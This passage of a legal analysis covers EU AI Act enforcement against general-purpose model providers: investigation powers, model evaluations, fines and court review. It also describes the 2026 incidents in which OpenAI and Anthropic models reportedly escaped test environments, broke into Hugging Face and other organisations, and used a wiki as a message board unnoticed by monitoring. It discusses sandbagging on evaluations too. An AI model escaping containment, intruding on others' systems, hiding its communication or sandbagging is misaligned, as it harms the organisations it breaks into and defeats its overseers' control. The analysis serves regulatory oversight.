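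The Commission got the exclusive competence it wanted but lost most of its freedom to define the Office's powers later, because it can now adopt implementing acts only on procedural matters such as time limits and access to files. The governments got their exceptions, although the one for police and border authorities, read literally, may protect less than they intended. Parliament got its clause on resources, but the clause does not guarantee a specific number of staff.

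### Industry, civil society and the data protection authorities

Most of the industry groups and campaigners in Niestadt's survey focused on deadlines, registration and staff training. But in a joint statement of 12 March, business associations asked for sectoral laws to govern AI in products that EU safety rules already covered. They succeeded for machinery, and national authorities continued to supervise AI in all the products listed in Annex I.

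BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delays and to weaker registration duties. Legislators restored registration in a simpler form but still postponed the high-risk rules. Researcher Kamrul Faisal was one of the few people in the survey to criticise the AI Office's wider powers directly, as part of his broader argument that simplification could weaken the Act's safeguards.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they saw benefits in central supervision but doubted that a general duty to cooperate would protect national authorities' ability to act independently. In their press release, they also asked for the law's articles to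 set out the limits of the Office's role (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor got a clearer list of systems and exceptions in Article 75 and a role for data protection authorities in the regulatory sandboxes. The Data Protection Board did not get the observer seat it wanted on the AI Board.

Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* explains that their most important concern was what would happen if the AI Office did not act. The four-month deadline only partly addresses that concern. If the Office declines Spain's request about the chatbot, even for lack of staff, Spain's authority receives the reasons but cannot open its own AI Act case against the provider. A data protection authority could still act if the chatbot also broke privacy law, as Italy's did when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT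 in 2023.

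## August 2026: how the Commission investigates, orders changes and fines

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. They are in Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act. The July amendment left these articles unchanged, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). So for the first eight days there were no detailed rules for using some of these powers.

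The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice. It has held these talks since 2025, expects to continue and perhaps intensify them, and may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. The talks save time when a provider has misunderstood a duty, but they also make supervision hard for outsiders to follow, because neither side has to publish anything about them.

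### Monitoring and complaints

Under Article 89, the AI Office can monitor providers without suspecting a breach, and can check whether signatories follow the code of practice. Providers have a general duty to cooperate. The Office also relies on information from outsiders, and the European Commission announced three reporting channels for August 2026. The fourth route in the table already existed under Article 85.

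| Who can report | What they can report | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream providers | Breaches by the provider of a general-purpose model | The AI Office's channel for downstream providers |
| People who work with a provider of models or AI systems | Any breach of the Act | The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool |
| Any person or company | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | The AI Office's Complaint Tool |
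| Any person or company | Breaches of the Act | A national market surveillance authority |

Suppose the recruitment firm from the earlier examples asks the Californian company about its model's limitations and gets no answer. The firm can complain under Article 89(2). The complaint must give the company's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions and explain why the firm thinks the company broke them. The Future of Life Institute considers downstream providers well placed to complain, because they have part of the model's documentation and know the model better than most people.

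The AI Office does not have to act on the complaint, and Article 89 sets no deadline for a reply. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the firm give its views before closing them without a fine.

The firm may hesitate to complain because its product depends on the Californian company's model. Uuk (2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, warned in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a provider could retaliate with worse access, higher prices or termination. Uuk asked for a rule to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation has no such rule, though the Commission promises to treat reports confidentially. It also states that people who volunteer documents agree that the Commission may give others access to them under its rules on the case file.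 A careful complainant should therefore mark its name and any identifying details as confidential from the start.

Members of the public have no dedicated channel for complaints about models. A novelist who thinks a provider has no proper copyright policy could complain to a national authority, which can ask the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act allows this route but notes that nobody has confirmed it in practice.

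Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a breach that a company is hiding. Article 87 protects them under the EU's whistleblower directive. That protection works through member states' national laws, so it helps an engineer in Dublin more than it helps one in California.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model it considers dangerous or wrongly classified. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, must support the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. It must inform the AI Board before using them, and the Board can give an opinion on the alert.

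The panel does not need to prove a breach. Outside experts will often start with little more than a company's public statements and their own tests. If the panel needs more information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the provider. The Commission may do so if the request is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. Article 90 gives the provider no right to comment before the panel sends an alert, but the provider can respond once the Commission asks it for information.

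### Requests for information

The first formal step will usually be a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

A provider has few grounds for refusing a request. It can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. It can also object that a question is excessive, because Article 78 allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but it remains responsible for mistakes in their answers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to decide in advance who will handle requests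 and check the answers for accuracy.

Under Articles 91 to 93, officials cannot search a model provider's offices. The European Union added inspection powers in July 2026, but only for AI systems. In a case about a model, the Commission therefore depends heavily on what the provider hands over, and it can fine the provider for leaving something out.

### Evaluating a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, if the model is in the upper tier. The Office must consult the AI Board first. Before requesting access to the model, it may also hold a structured dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, but the provider has no right to insist on one.

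The Act allows access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to call a model, or through other appropriate technical means, "including source code". The Implementing Regulation is more specific. Depending on the aims of the evaluation, the Commission may request access to:

- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's internal state during use, which evaluators may inspect and change
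- everything that the provider's own employees can access

The Commission's decision must specify the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, because a large automated test would be impossible if the provider allowed only a hundred requests an hour. The provider must also ensure that technical or other constraints do not materially hinder the evaluation.

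Evaluators who suspect a model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, need more than API access. Uuk cites METR, which tests advanced models and reported that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging". Evaluators who have the weights can retrain the model to bring out any hidden abilities, or study its internal activity while it answers.

The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to answer them. In its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, calls for this power to be removed. It argues that providers need logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 requires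 them to protect systemic-risk models against attack.

Both concerns are legitimate. If the Commission turned off every log, an intruder might copy the weights during an evaluation without leaving a trace. But a company doesn't need to read the Commission's prompts to protect its servers. The Commission could have the company stop recording the content of tests while an independent party records who connects. The phrase "to the extent necessary" allows this arrangement but does not require it.

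The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation and does not expressly mention versions of a model without safeguards. Uuk had asked for rules on both. The lack of a rule on versions without safeguards is probably less serious, because the Commission may request the same access that employees have, and companies' own testers use such versions.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, through public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel.

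The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. In assessing this, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources; the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract from the previous year does not automatically disqualify an expert. Each expert must also file a declaration of interests.

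These rules are looser than those of some other EU bodies. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But far fewer people can evaluate advanced AI models than medicines, and many have worked for the companies that make the models. Uuk therefore proposed accepting experts with recent industry jobs until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that.

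Uuk also wanted to ban evaluators from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment, but the Commission did not include this. The omission is harder to defend, because the ban would not have excluded anyone with past experience, and an evaluator who hopes to work next year for the company they are evaluating has a reason to be lenient.

Providers can raise concerns about an expert's competence or independence. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also remove an expert whose circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

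### Commitments and orders

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request three kinds of measures under Article 93. These requests, as the Act calls them, are orders in practice, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

| Measure | When the Commission can request it |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Article 53 or 54, such as completing the documentation or appointing an EU representative | When necessary and appropriate |
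| Steps to reduce a systemic risk | When an evaluation has also raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | When necessary and appropriate |

The first row does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can fine a company that reports serious incidents late. But read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order better reporting only if an evaluation shows that this is necessary to reduce a systemic risk.

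Before the AI Office requests a measure, it may start a structured dialogue in which the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. Suppose testers find that the Californian company's model helps beginners write working exploits. The company might promise to restrict those abilities to vetted security firms and to have outsiders test its filters every three months. The Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

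Article 93 allows binding commitments only on systemic risks. A provider with an inadequate copyright policy can promise to improve it, but cannot close its case through a binding commitment.

If the provider offers nothing acceptable, the Commission can issue an order. Article 94 gives the provider the rights that manufacturers have under the EU's product-safety enforcement rules. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

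How a recall works depends on how the company supplies the model. If customers use it through an API, the company can switch off access in the EU within hours, though the recruitment firm's tool would stop working too. If people have downloaded the weights, the Commission could make the company remove the official download, but nobody could get back all the copies already on thousands of computers.

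The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and preliminary evidence of a breach. Uuk supported this power but criticised limiting it to the period before proceedings, a limit the final regulation kept. The limit is odd, since a danger may become clear only halfway through an investigation. The Commission could still use its ordinary powers under Article 93 then.

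### The maximum fine

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93

The first ground probably covers more than the duties on documentation, copyright and safety. The Future of Life Institute argues that it also includes procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model.

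The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger provider. The two limits are equal at €500 million because 0.03 × €500 million = €15 million.

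This could be harsh on small providers. For the company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of its annual turnover. Under the rules for AI systems, small companies and many mid-sized ones face the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such provision. The Commission must still set a proportionate fine, so a start-up that makes a minor mistake should pay far less than €15 million.

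Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for misleading answers and refused access. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for problems with information and access, but Article 101 does not contain it. A similar maximum applies to incorrect information about AI systems. Applying it to models would have given large companies a reason to refuse access, since the fine for refusing might have been much smaller than the fine for what an evaluation revealed.

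When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or the code of practice. Signatories to the code therefore have another argument for a lower fine, though the Act does not specify any reduction.

The Commission's power to impose daily penalties on model providers is unclear. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but does not state when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to clarify this. The final regulation mentions the payments again in its rules on time limits, but specifies neither. The Commission could still try to impose them, but the provider would have a good argument in court that the Act does not clearly allow it.

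### The provider's defence

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The reply can be up to 50 pages, in at least 12-point type and with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length.

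The provider can also see the case file, but only after it receives the findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Normally, a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the other documents in the file without redactions. The provider names these people in advance, and they must not pass on what they read, even to the provider. Nobody on the provider's side can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

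Suppose a rival developer has told the Commission how its safeguards work, and the Commission uses this as evidence that the Californian company's safeguards are inadequate. The Californian company's outside experts can check the comparison, but its engineers never see the rival's methods. This protects trade secrets well but makes the defence harder, because the people who understand the model best cannot read all the evidence.

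If the Commission plans to disclose a document that someone claims is confidential, that person has one week to object. If they object, the Commission can still order disclosure, but must give reasons and wait at least another week.

The Commission closes the proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the decision relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

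### Five years to impose a fine

The Commission has five years from the day of a breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends. Any step the Commission takes to investigate the breach, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total may not exceed ten years, not counting time when the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

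Suppose the Californian company releases its model on 13 September 2027 but publishes the required training summary only on 1 March 2028. The Commission has until about 1 March 2033 to impose a fine. If it requests information on 1 March 2031, the deadline moves to 2036. Further requests could extend it, but not beyond March 2038. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

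### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The table compares CCIA Europe's main requests with the draft and the final text. Some of the draft text is taken from quotations in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

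| What CCIA Europe wanted | March draft | Final regulation | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | Partly |
| Exceptions to the 50-page limit | None | None | No |
| A way to object to an expert | None | Providers can submit reasoned concerns | Largely |
| A duty on experts to delete data afterwards | None | The deletion duty that authorities have also applies to experts | Yes |
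| A say in how providers share live data | Commission decides | Commission may invite proposals before it decides | Partly |
| API access first, other access as a last resort | Access up to employee level | The same, if appropriate to the evaluation's aims | Mostly not |
| No power over logging | Provider must "disable and remove" logs on request | Provider must "disable" them | No |
| No interim measures | Allowed | Allowed | No |
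| Reopening of closed cases only for significant new evidence | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of reasons is not exhaustive | Partly |
| Interruptions that pause the five-year period | They restart it | They restart it | No |

The Commission made concessions mainly on fairness and data protection, and kept all its main powers. A company may still have only three weeks to answer findings that took officials a year to prepare, although it can ask for an extension. CCIA Europe proposed four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which would have delayed a long investigation only slightly.

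CCIA Europe's argument about last resorts is only partly right, because Article 92 requires the Commission to seek information first for compliance checks but not for investigations of systemic risk, where deep access is most useful. Article 92(2) also expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the Scientific Panel for evaluations, although CCIA Europe objected to the direct appointment of panel members on the grounds that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models.

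Uuk wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation provides for neither. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches by providers of AI systems, but Articles 88 to 94 and 101 contain no similar duty for models, so the public could learn less about cases involving models.

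### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase gives providers some reason not to appeal just to gain time. Under the EU treaties, a provider can also challenge other binding decisions, such as one demanding access to its model's weights, but the Court then rules only on whether the decision is lawful.

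Challenging a decision in court does not automatically suspend it, so the provider has to ask the judges for a suspension. A suspension matters especially for decisions on access, because without one, officials could see the source code before the provider wins its case. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association that PPC Land cites, complained that the draft regulation gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying, and the final version does not add one.

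Interim measures are probably the easiest part of the regulation to challenge. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act does not give the Commission power to impose them on models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model when necessary, so interim measures only let it act sooner. But it adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, not for the measures in Article 93. If the Commission had to stop a dangerous release quickly, it would have a stronger legal basis if it used Article 93 directly and relied on the urgency exception to the right to be heard.

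## August to December 2026: the first requests for information and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The Commission first used its powers over model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

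Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They had two strands:

| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Who received a request | Some developers of "the most advanced" models | More than 30 companies |
| Who did not need one | Developers already in close contact with the AI Office | Companies that had published their training summary and answered informal questions |
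| What the Commission asked about | Protection against theft of the model by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, the use made of outsiders' safety advice, and monitoring after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules |

Virkkunen did not name any recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked them.

Press reports differ on the number of requests. Euractiv gives "more than 30" for the copyright strand alone, while Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the same figure as the total. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an AFP story, refers to dozens of companies. Euractiv's figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen. If Euractiv is right, the number of safety requests is not public.

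Copyright was an easy place to start because anyone can see whether a company has published its training summary, and many companies still had published little or nothing.

The choice of recipients for the safety strand is harder to assess. According to Cornelißen, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests went mainly to companies without informal contacts with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had such contacts, so the two companies whose models had just broken into other organisations may not have received a request in August. Informal talks are quicker, and a company may be more open in them. But Article 101 allows a fine for a misleading answer to a formal request, and not for one given in an informal talk.

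### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had left the test environment during internal testing at OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models and records that no customer data was stolen.

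Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had gained access to three other organisations during testing (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (JURIST, 2026) also reports that both companies told EU officials.

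If the official is right, Benifei was wrong about how the Commission found out. But the official did not say how long before publication the companies called, and a few hours' notice would not have helped much. Benifei's wider point still holds, because the Commission depended on the companies to tell it.

### OpenAI's incident report

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission told Reuters two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. That report did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but Euractiv had separately reported that OpenAI notified the EU of that breach under the AI Act.

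Regnier would not say when the report on the wiki arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them between two and 15 days after they become aware of their model's involvement. Cornelißen cites an article by The Next Web, a technology news site, that says OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. If OpenAI filed its report only in September, it may well have missed the deadline.

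There may not have been a deadline, however, because agents leaving messages on a wiki do not obviously count as a serious incident under the code. OpenAI may have reported something it did not have to. Regnier seemed more concerned with the content of such reports. He said they were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

### The September warning and ENISA's tests

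At the Commission's press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

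Regnier described this power without announcing that the Commission would use it. He also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was an overstatement, since the Commission had so far only sent letters to model providers. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because a recall can only remove a model that has reached the market, not one that exists only on its developer's servers.

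The day before the briefing, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies appear to have given it access voluntarily. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model months earlier, before access to models could become mandatory. ENISA can help the AI Office understand what a model can do, but it has no power to enforce the Act against the provider. Officials also learn little from testing a model's hacking ability about how well its developer contains the model.

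### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents. The experts also discussed whether developers can still monitor their models, and the prospect of self-improving AI, according to the Commission. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). She said the Commission had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, asking whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

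The experts were worried about developers' security. They thought that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their developers intended. That same day, however, Virkkunen called the EU's existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was already facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

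Virkkunen spoke about the requests again in Dublin on 14 October, still without naming any company. The names appeared that day in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Some outlets took Virkkunen's speech as confirmation of an investigation into both companies, but she could equally have been referring to the August requests.

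In November a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

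*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters of the think tank cep, draws on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the models' behaviour, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. Some of the models' written reasoning apparently showed that they recognised their actions as illegitimate. But Küsters points out that finding such a passage afterwards is much easier than raising an alarm in time among millions of records.

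### The investigations that may follow

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Its unnamed sources said the investigations could open in December but might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received" from both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported both accounts on 6 December, when the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

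The Commission would have to open formal proceedings to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but opening them would not mean that it had found a breach. Once it opened proceedings, it could no longer order interim measures.

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which two MEPs and several researchers joined. The letter asks the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also asks the EU to develop the ability to check what companies report about their training compute and test results.

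Fifteen weeks of letters is not unusual for a complicated case, and a rushed decision would be easier to overturn. But providers release new models while a case is still under way. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the July breach, and by September ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra. A finding in 2027 about how OpenAI tested a model in 2026 would matter mainly as a rule for later models.

### The case that the Act does not apply

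To fine either company over the escapes, the Commission must first show that the AI Act applied. Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This probably does not help OpenAI or Anthropic much, since they develop models to sell. Article 2(8) is broader and exempts any research, testing or development activity on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service.

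Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has gone into service (Bot Mutiny). Küsters similarly thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, but he regards this as a gap that the EU should close.

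Even without the exemption in Article 2(8), a company could argue that it had no duties yet for an unreleased model. Article 55 binds providers, who by definition place a model on the market, and OpenAI did not supply anything to anyone when its models broke into Hugging Face.

### The Commission's reading

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, took the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

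Article 2(8) exempts testing from the Act, but the exemption arguably does not cover breaking into another company's servers, which is not a test in any ordinary sense. The article also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, which suggests that legislators cared about whether outsiders could get hurt. It would be strange if the Act covered a planned trial on a few volunteers but not an uncontrolled attack on a company.

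The real-world testing clause is of limited use, however. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies, so an accident does not fit the definition. A larger difficulty is that, even without the exemption, the Commission would have to name an obligation that the company broke, and the Act contains no explicit rule against letting an unreleased model escape.

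The comparison with a virus also weakens the official's argument. A laboratory that leaks a virus has usually broken safety rules that already applied inside the building. If the Commission does not enforce anything in the testing phase, no such rules applied then.

Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc). Article 55 supports this approach better, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large initial training run. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and signatories to the code promise to test models during training and to stop development if the risk is unacceptable.

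These rules make it hard to argue that the Act does not cover the period before release at all. Still, the companies could answer that the duties exist to prepare a model for the market, and that neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can widen the Act. A court might reconcile the two positions by holding that a company has to answer for its tests only once it releases the model. Article 2(8) would then postpone supervision rather than prevent it. If OpenAI later sold the unreleased model in the EU, the AI Office could ask how the company had assessed the risk of escape the summer before.

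### Was one of the models already on sale?

The dispute over the exemption might be unnecessary. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released in Europe, so OpenAI must already secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol fell outside the exemption if the model was on the EU market by the weekend of the breach.

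This conflicts with Bot Mutiny's summary, which assumes the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. The two accounts may describe different models, since *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a second, more capable and unreleased model also took part in the Hugging Face breach.

Under the guidelines, the rules could cover even the unreleased model. If it came from the same initial training run as a product that OpenAI was already selling in the EU, the Commission could treat both as one model already on the market. Only OpenAI knows whether the two share a training run, so this is an obvious question for a request for information. The same question arises for the Anthropic models.

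### What a ruling would turn on

| Question | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Had the model, or another version from the same training run, reached the EU market? | If so, Article 2(8) no longer protects tests on it |
| Does the exemption cover what a model does outside the test environment? | If not, the Commission still has to identify a duty that applied |
| Which duty did the company break? | Article 55 mentions development in the duty to assess risks, but not in the duties on incidents and cybersecurity |
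| How badly was the EU affected? | Systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, and one breached platform may not be enough |
| Did the failure continue after 2 August 2026? | A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before its power to fine began |

The last question could matter a lot for the summer's incidents, because both companies disclosed them before 2 August. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, so a breach in July was possible. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weak security or a poor risk assessment continued into the autumn. This may be one reason it asked how both companies had changed their practices.

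The fourth row may be harder for the Commission in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. According to Stanciuc, the Commission asked in its requests whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, so it apparently did not know.

The Commission's best chance is probably to build a case around models already on sale and use the escapes as evidence. If a company told the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report that its test environments were secure, and its models then escaped from one, the Office has good reason to doubt the rest of the report. The argument that an escape amounts to a release is much weaker. For a model that is entirely new and has never been sold, the companies have the stronger reading of the law.

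Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, and it may not rule soon. The companies have answered the Commission's questions, so there is no refusal to dispute in court. A judgment would probably require the Commission to take a binding decision, such as a fine or an order, and one of the companies to challenge it.

### If testing stays outside the Act

Developers run their most demanding tests before release, often on models with fewer safeguards. If those tests are exempt, the AI Office will learn of an escape only when the developer or the victim reports it. Küsters compares this unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release tests, through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

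A reporting rule of this kind seems worthwhile even if the companies are right about the law. Reporting would take a developer very little effort compared with the test itself, and officials would not have to approve or watch research. Supervising all internal testing would be a much bigger step, and the AI Office's small safety unit could not do it well. Guidance would not bind a company that disagreed with it, so a firm duty to report escapes by unreleased models would probably need an amendment to the Act.

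Reporting also does not help the organisation that a model has broken into. The EU has no AI liability directive because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Benifei, who argues for a new European approach. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit in the United States has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The case concerns unauthorised access to a computer, so it does not depend on whether the models were on the market.

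## Who should supervise the most capable models: the Commission, an independent agency or national authorities

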